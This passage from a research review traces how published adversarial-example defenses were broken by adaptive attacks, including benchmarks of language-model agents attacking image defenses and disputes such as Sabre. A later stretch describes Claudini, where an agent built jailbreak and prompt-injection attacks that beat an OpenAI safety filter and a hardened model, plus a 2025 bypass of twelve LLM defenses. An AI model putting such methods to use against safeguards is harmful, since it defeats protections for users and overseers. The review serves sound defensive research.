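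If a stronger, tailored attack lowers a model's accuracy below the AutoAttack figure, RobustBench can use the lower number, as it does for MeanSparse. That makes entries easier to correct, but someone has to build the tailored attack first.

### Can anyone automate an adaptive attack?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need tuning to the particular defense. None of their strategies would have worked on all thirteen defenses. For example, matching logits defeated The Odds Are Odd, while breaking k-Winners-Take-All required averaging gradients over thousands of noisy copies of the image.

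But they also found that every attack they needed could be built from known techniques. This suggests that a program might search combinations of those techniques. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) built such a program in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*. It tries different attack algorithms and settings, different losses, and changes to the network such as replacing a layer that has no useful gradient. They tested it on 24 defenses. On ten of them it found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the others it did about as well or better.

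The two results are compatible. Yao and colleagues automated the choice among components that people had defined beforehand. Tramèr and colleagues often succeeded by reading a defense's code and noticing something unexpected, such as a missing sign operation or a logarithm that caused rounding errors. A search over fixed components would get around such a problem only if its designers had included a suitable component.

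Language models can read code, so they offer a stronger test. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured whether agents built on language models could break published defenses without human help. These agents are programs that let a model write and run code, inspect the results and decide what to do next. Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, also worked on this benchmark.

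To find defenses, the team began with 612,495 papers and used automatic filters to select 1,652 that seemed to propose one. It read these by hand and kept 211 sufficiently different defenses with public code. Most of the code would not run even after a few hours of work, usually because it needed outdated software or lacked instructions. This left 51 implementations from 46 papers. The team added 24 defenses from a Google course on evaluating robustness, which reimplements ideas from the literature in code that is short and easy to analyze.

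An agent receives the defense's code, a working version of the model, the perturbation limit and 1,000 images, and may also receive the paper. It must return altered versions of the images. The benchmark counts a defense as broken if its accuracy on them falls below half of its accuracy on natural images. This standard is looser than the one most of the re-evaluations used. A defense with 80% natural accuracy would count as broken at 39%, although an ordinary network would fall to about 0%. The Mądry network would barely avoid counting as broken, since its 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack is just over half of its 87.3% natural accuracy.

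The same team reported newer results at ICML in July 2025 (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025). The table combines these results with the preprint's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All the models named are from Anthropic.

| Agent | Course exercises broken | Real defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

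The exercises contain real ideas from the literature, so the large difference seems to come mostly from the code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defenses. Testing only on the exercises would not have shown this improvement.

The preprint also shows where the agents failed. Carlini and colleagues divided the task into four steps and counted how many of the 51 real defenses Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through at each:

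| Step | Defenses completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model correctly on an image | 31 |
| Obtain a usable gradient | 22 |
| Make a one-step attack work | 13 |
| Make an iterative attack work | 11 |

Half of the 40 failures occurred at the first step, before the agent began an attack. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written in the first version of TensorFlow, an old machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that version does not have. This difficulty has little to do with designing an adaptive attack, though an expert might also find such code tedious.

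Other failures concerned the attack itself. In one case, the agent replaced a step that had no gradient with an invented gradient that returned the sum of the pixels, which gave the attack a gradient but no useful direction. When an iterative attack stalled because of obfuscated gradients, the agent never found the right fix, even though Athalye and colleagues had published solutions seven years earlier. Giving agents a paper showing how to break a defense did not help much, so a lack of published knowledge was probably not the main obstacle.

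The 37% is only a rough measure of how far agents are from human experts. The collection includes a few forms of adversarial training, which no known attack breaks completely, so even a perfect attacker might not reach 100%. Some of the defenses also have published attacks that the models could have seen in training, and gradient-free attacks can break some others without any analysis of their design. Carlini and colleagues also warn that they may have used simplified versions of the defenses or poor settings, so a successful attack in the benchmark does not prove that the original defense is broken.

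The scores also date from 2025, and language-model agents have improved since then. More recently, *Claudini* (2026) tested whether agents could develop better attacks on a different kind of target, language models. One type of attack gets a model to ignore its safety training, and another, called prompt injection, hides instructions in text that the model processes. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) bypassed defenses against both with stronger adaptive attacks, showing that they had the same problem as the image defenses.

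In the main experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 received more than 30 attack methods, their earlier results and a program that scored new methods under a fixed computing budget. It then proposed, tested and revised its own methods, usually for 100 rounds. Against a safety filter from OpenAI, its best method succeeded on 80% of 40 harmful requests that the agent had not seen, compared with 47.5% for the best existing method. A second, independent run reached 75%. Against a 70-billion-parameter model trained to resist prompt injection, success rose from 82% to 100%, although the agent had developed the method on other models and for a different task.

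Most of the progress came from recombining parts of existing attacks and adjusting their settings, and new ideas were rare. When the agent started with only one earlier method, though still with internet access, its best loss was 2.12 instead of 0.12 (lower is better). This supports the idea behind the search by Yao and colleagues, that a program can assemble strong attacks from known components. But the agent did more than tune settings, since by its sixth experiment it had beaten the best result from a conventional program that tuned 25 existing methods for 100 trials each.

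*Claudini* proposes making this kind of automated search the minimum requirement for evaluating a defense. This is reasonable, because a successful attack refutes a robustness claim whether a person or a program designed it. The experiments do not show whether agents can replace experts, because people had already prepared the models, the earlier attacks and the scoring program. In AutoAdvExBench, agents first had to get unfamiliar research code working, and they failed most often at that step.

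## What authors, reviewers and later defenses did with the lessons

The re-evaluations of 2017, 2018 and 2020 give a rough record of how researchers tested their defenses, and Tramèr and colleagues saw clear progress. By their count, the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. They partly credited guidelines and other community efforts. Yet the better-tested defenses of 2020 also failed, and some later papers repeated mistakes already described in the re-evaluations.

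### Counting adaptive tests

At most ten of the thirteen papers included an adaptive analysis, so "nearly all" is an overstatement. Tramèr and colleagues found none in the papers on the sparse Fourier transform and the Max-Mahalanobis center loss, and no explicit one in the EMPIR paper. For six of the other ten, they describe an attack that the authors had designed against their own defense. For the remaining four, which include k-Winners-Take-All and Ensemble Diversity, they discuss only standard and transfer attacks.

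The count also depends on how one defines an adaptive attack. If a defense is just a network trained in a new way, ordinary PGD already attacks the complete defense. If any attack on the complete defense counts as adaptive, twelve of the thirteen papers qualify, all except the one on the sparse Fourier transform, but so do at least seven of the nine ICLR 2018 papers. Of the other two, Guo and colleagues never attacked their image transformations and classifier together, and PixelDefend dismissed such attacks as impractical after its own attempt failed.

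| Re-evaluation | Adaptive testing (count from 2020) | Papers with any attack on the complete defense | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, ten detectors | Close to zero | – | Missing for seven of ten |
| 2018, nine ICLR papers | One third | At least seven of nine | Complete for four of nine |
| 2020, thirteen defenses | Nearly all | Twelve of thirteen | Available for all thirteen |

Under the looser rule, practice improved only a little between 2018 and 2020. Athalye and colleagues wrote that all nine ICLR papers argued for high robustness to adaptive white-box attacks, though Guo and colleagues argued this without testing it. The one-third figure must come from a stricter rule, and Tramèr and colleagues do not list the papers that met it.

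Comparing 2017 with later years has a different problem, because the 2017 sample contains only detectors. An attacker can easily leave out a detector that is separate from the classifier, which isn't possible when the defense is the retrained classifier itself. Comparing detectors with detectors is therefore fairer. The 2020 sample has four defenses that work mainly by detection: The Odds Are Odd, Yu's noise and step-count tests, Yin's asymmetrical training, and temporal dependency for speech. All four papers report attempts to fool the detector as well as the classifier. Almost nobody tried this in 2017, so it is the best evidence that practice improved.

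### Borrowed attacks

Adaptive attacks became more common, but their quality improved less. Authors commonly reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense, without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that attack papers contributed to this. Those papers usually showed only the final, successful attack, not how the attackers had found it or what they had tried before.

For each defense, "On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" (2020) describes, in order, the attackers' first impressions, their guesses about its weaknesses, the attempts that failed and the attack that worked. It ends with exercises for the reader. The attackers also asked people not to copy these attacks as templates, because someone can build a weak defense that stops any given attack. For example, rounding an undefended network's logits to extremely fine steps leaves almost every image's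 label unchanged and does not remove the adversarial examples. But it makes the gradient zero or undefined everywhere, so plain PGD cannot make progress, though an attacker who knows about the rounding can remove it.

Authors who designed their own attacks could still design weak ones. Yang and colleagues tried two on ME-Net, the defense that deletes and reconstructs pixels. One computed a perturbation for the reconstructed image and added it to the original. The other restricted the gradient to large-scale patterns, because the reconstruction keeps mostly those. Both did significantly worse than PGD with BPDA, a generic method. An attack designed for a particular defense should do better than a generic one, so these results mainly showed that the two designs were poor.

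Ignorance of adaptive attacks doesn't fully explain the gaps either. ICLR 2020 reviewers accepted two defense papers by Pang and colleagues. The group tested mixup inference with a weak adaptive attack, but tested the Max-Mahalanobis center loss only with standard attacks.

Carlini and Wagner ended their 2017 paper with five recommendations: use strong attacks, show that white-box attacks fail, report false positives along with true positives, test on more than MNIST, and release the code. They said most of the papers they had examined followed none of these. By 2020 researchers had largely adopted the recommendations that mainly take diligence. All thirteen groups shared their code, and eleven of the thirteen defenses had results on CIFAR-10. Building a convincing white-box attack takes more skill, and most of the failures in 2020 were failures to build one.

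### What released code made possible

In 2017 Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors because their authors had not released the code and did not supply it when asked. When Athalye and colleagues wrote their paper, complete code was public for adversarial training, local intrinsic dimensionality, the five image transformations and random resizing, but not for the other five ICLR defenses. Dhillon and colleagues had released the code for one of those five, stochastic activation pruning, by the time the paper was published. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues could get the code for every defense they studied, either publicly or by asking.

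The code let attackers find problems that the papers did not reveal. In the main text of the mixup inference paper, the adaptive attack averages finished adversarial examples, but in the appendix it averages gradients at each step, which would have been much stronger. Only the code showed that Pang and colleagues had used the weaker method. Yu and colleagues never defined PGD in their paper, so a reader could not have known that the paper's version lacked the sign operation.

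When Tramèr's group studied the generative classifier by Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, it worked from the released code and mostly set aside the theory behind it. The group thinks knowing what an implementation does is often more useful than knowing why its authors expect it to work. For the temporal dependency defense, however, the group got the defense's code from its authors but not the code for their attack.

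Rebuilding a defense can introduce errors. Carlini's faulty copy of stochastic activation pruning made the defense look weak for the wrong reason. According to Dhillon and Carlini, he should have noticed the error because his copy needed a different setting from the one in the original paper. Carlini took sole responsibility for the mistake. The same risk applies to the seven detectors rebuilt in 2017, and it is greatest where the result depended on how well the attackers trained their copy, as with Metzen's detector. Such errors are easier to catch when attackers release their code, as Athalye and colleagues did for their attacks and their copies of all the defenses.

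### What the three samples can show

The attackers did not choose any of the samples at random, so the combined results don't show what percentage of all defenses fail.

Carlini and Wagner examined the first seven papers that proposed detectors. This set was complete at the time, but it covers one type of defense in its first year or so. Athalye and colleagues examined every ICLR 2018 defense that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. They excluded two papers with proofs and one, by Tramèr and others, that claimed only black-box robustness. Their sample is informative about one conference in one year. It also includes local intrinsic dimensionality, which its authors had not proposed as a defense.

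Tramèr and colleagues chose defenses by two criteria in 2020. Each defense had to have been accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, so independent reviewers had found it interesting and sound. It also had to illustrate some idea clearly, and if two defenses used the same idea or seemed likely to fail in the same situations, the group picked only one. Selecting for variety makes their paper a better tutorial but a worse survey, because if twenty defenses shared one flawed idea, the sample would contain at most one of them.

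The attackers chose The Odds Are Odd because they thought it relied on a common misconception, and the Max-Mahalanobis center loss because it strengthened an earlier defense and looked like a strong candidate. They at first expected Yin's detectors to withstand their attacks. Temporal dependency was the only defense they had seen at these conferences that did not concern image classification.

Tramèr and colleagues state that they reported on every defense they had initially selected. Thirteen successes out of thirteen would mean little if they had discarded the defenses that survived. However, they also explain that they picked the defense based on error-correcting codes because another ensemble had turned out not to be robust. That sounds like a choice made along the way, which is slightly at odds with their statement, but it doesn't suggest that they hid a failure.

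Even a random sample of thirteen defenses would leave room for doubt. If one defense in five were sound, such a sample would contain no sound ones about 5% of the time ($0.8^{13} \approx 0.055$). The results do support the narrower conclusion that acceptance at a leading conference, even with an adaptive attack in the paper, was not good evidence that a defense worked.

A failed evaluation doesn't prove that the underlying idea is worthless. Tramèr and colleagues stress that they were testing evaluations, and that they "do not wish to claim" the techniques have no merit. Some versions might well improve robustness. ME-Net is the best example, since its classifier kept about 10% accuracy under attack without any adversarial training. But they also note that most of the thirteen defenses didn't help even partially, because the attacks reduced accuracy to that of an undefended model. Reviving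 any of these ideas would require new evidence from a strong adaptive attack.

### How the authors responded

Before submitting their paper, Tramèr and colleagues wrote to the researchers behind all thirteen defenses and offered them code or adversarial examples to check the results. Twelve groups replied and acknowledged that the attacks worked. The thirteenth did not respond. This account is the attackers' own summary of private messages, but the paper names every defense, so any of the twelve groups could have contradicted it. The attackers also believed that no deployed system relied on these defenses, which made it safer to publish.

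If authors acknowledge privately that a defense was broken but don't revise the paper, someone who finds only that paper will still read the old accuracy figures. Some authors did publish corrections. In 2017, the follow-up paper on defensive distillation acknowledged that attackers could evade the original method. The correction on stochastic activation pruning instead concerned an error by the attackers, and an author of the defense helped write it.

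In 2018 Athalye and colleagues thanked authors from five of the seven papers whose defenses they had broken for discussing those defenses with them. They mention two replies, one from Guo and colleagues about image quilting and one from Ma and colleagues about the purpose of their detector. Both replies narrowed the original claims without disputing the measurements. The disagreement with Liao and colleagues over their denoiser was only about the threat model.

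Athalye and colleagues had tried to rule out such arguments by keeping to each paper's claimed threat model, including its limit on the size of the perturbation. They pointed out that attackers can often fool a defense with changes that are invisible but larger than the paper allows. Such an attack would show that the defense is of limited use without disproving the paper's claim.

The disagreement over adversarial logit pairing was about which model to test, because Kannan and colleagues had not released the models behind their published figures. An outsider can hardly resolve this without those models to attack. A similar problem came up in 2024 with a defense that changed each time someone broke it.

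### Sabre

The 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top computer security conference, accepted a paper on Sabre, a defense that removes noise from images before a network classifies them. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, argued that the reviewers could have rejected the paper from its figures, without running any code.

One figure showed Sabre with more than 60% accuracy on MNIST at a perturbation budget of 0.5. This is impossible, as it was for error-correcting codes five years earlier, because at that budget an attacker can turn every image the same grey. Another figure showed 83% accuracy without an attack and 94% under attack. Sabre's authors explained that their defense had removed noise from the images and so made them easier to classify. Carlini replied that leaving the images unchanged would then result in lower accuracy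 than the paper's attacks did, which means those attacks were extremely weak.

Sabre appeared robust because a single line in its evaluation code applied BPDA to the image transformation, which made the attack use a stand-in gradient even though the transformation already had a usable one. When Carlini removed the BPDA wrapper, accuracy fell to 0%.

Sabre's team said its first code release had been incomplete and published a new version. This version rounds the pixel values, a step the paper had not described. The formula in the code rounds to one decimal place at a perturbation budget of 8/255 and to whole numbers at 0.3, the usual budget for MNIST. This time the attack needed BPDA on the rounding step, where it was missing. Carlini added it, again by changing one line, and broke the new version too.

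After the second break, Sabre's authors told Carlini that their fix needed a further adjustment for CIFAR-10. By his account, he wrote to them six times in six weeks without getting code or a description of the change, and the conference's program chairs could not get the information either. He published his criticism on May 6, 2024, and the new code arrived three weeks later. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, records what happened to each version:

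| Version of Sabre | What the authors had changed | What Carlini changed | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | – | Removed BPDA from the image transformation | 0% |
| First revision | Added a rounding step | Added BPDA to the rounding step | Below the baseline |
| Second revision | Changed about 300 lines | Commented out one line during the attack | 0% |
| Third revision | Undid many changes and added new components | Added a minus sign to one of the attack's settings | Broken; no figure in the summary |

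Sabre's authors defended leaving the rounding out of the paper, saying that it was not fundamental to their method and that a conference paper has limited space. Because of the omission, a reader could not have rebuilt the system the authors were later defending from the published paper alone. Carlini answered that if the defense fails without the rounding, the paper should have described it, and if the rounding is unnecessary, the first attack had already broken the defense. This account of the exchange comes mainly from Carlini, but his argument doesn't depend on the details of their correspondence.

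The episode also shows a practical limit of adaptive attacks. Athalye and colleagues had written in 2018 that an attacker must start again when the designer changes a defense. That rule is fair to the designer, but it lets the designer maintain a claim by changing the defense repeatedly, and the attacker must spend time on each new version. At some point, the burden of proof should shift to the designer. After three broken versions, others have no reason to study a fourth until its designers present strong evidence that it works.

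### Peer review

Carlini also criticized a paper published at the same conference a year before Sabre. It reported that an attacker who could change each pixel by up to 2.5 succeeded only about 30% of the time. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a change of 2.5 is meaningless. The paper also claimed that attackers could not fool the classifier even if they overwrote the central 90% of an image. On MNIST, that area contains nearly the whole digit.

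Carlini said he did not know why reviewers kept accepting such papers. He guessed that people underestimate the difficulty of the problem. A reviewer who received a claimed proof of a famous mathematical conjecture would be suspicious and ask an expert, even without understanding the proof, but reviewers are less suspicious of a claim to have solved adversarial examples. He also thought the reviewers, who are volunteers, had lacked either the expertise or the time to check the papers properly.

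Reviewers at a leading conference missed errors in these two papers that a short calculation would have exposed. The two cases don't show how often this happens, because nobody outside the review process sees the flawed papers that reviewers reject. Tramèr's sample has the same limitation, since all thirteen papers had passed review.

The incentives to check published work also seem weak. By 2024 Carlini had broken more than 30 published defenses and about a dozen unpublished ones. He estimated that hundreds or thousands of people could now do the same, and was surprised that dozens of them weren't competing to test each defense accepted at a top conference. He offered to buy dinner for anyone who broke the next defense published at a major security conference before he did. Breaking a defense with a one-line change takes time and teaches researchers little that is new, which may be why few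 people bother. Carlini called the attack on Sabre "entirely uninteresting".

### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

The next dispute concerned an error by the attackers. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) introduced a defense that builds an ensemble from a single network by combining its predictions on several resolutions of the same image. A few months later, an attack paper first titled *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* claimed to have reduced the defense's robust accuracy to nearly zero. The original subtitle stated flatly that the defense was not robust.

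In January 2025 the defense's side replied in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the attack had changed pixels by up to 160/255, which is 20 times the budget of 8/255. An attack that succeeds with changes that large does not test a claim of robustness to changes of at most 8/255.

The reply concedes that adaptive attacks within the proper limit reveal some vulnerability in the defense, but maintains that the remaining robustness is "non-trivial" and well above the near-zero figure. The attack paper now has a more neutral title, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), and cites the reply. The original near-zero result should no longer count as evidence against the defense, though the defense's original figures also need revision.

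An error like this is much easier to detect than a weak attack. Anyone can check an adversarial example by subtracting the original image, finding the largest difference and running the classifier on the altered image, without understanding or repeating the attack. When attackers publish their altered images along with their code, others can do this within minutes. Tramèr and colleagues had offered such images to the researchers behind every defense they tested.

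The reply also argues that when attacks within the limit fool the defense, people often misread the altered images similarly. If so, the usual test is unfair to the defense, because it assumes that a change of 8/255 never affects what a person sees. The labelling experiment by Bartoldson and colleagues gives this some support, but they classed only about 28% of the successful attacks on their best network as invalid, so most of the images still showed recognizable objects that the network got wrong. How much the argument helps this defense depends on how many of its errors people share. Ideally, independent labellers would count those shared errors without knowing which answer favors the defense.

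### Larger models

Carlini worried in 2024 that researchers were still making basic errors on small image datasets while companies were deploying much larger models. In 2026 Zhang and colleagues wrote that the robustness of image recognition was still largely unsolved. They ran plain PGD on publicly available networks, and the resulting pictures also misled commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In several hundred attempts to make models misidentify people or let sexual images through, success rates ranged from 22% to 100%. The results show that attackers can still succeed with methods about a decade old. They don't show whether researchers now evaluate defenses better, because Zhang and colleagues tested products rather than published defenses.

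Published defenses for language models have fared much like the earlier image defenses. In 2025 Nasr and colleagues bypassed twelve of them, with attack success rates above 90% against most, although the papers introducing most of these defenses had reported rates near zero.
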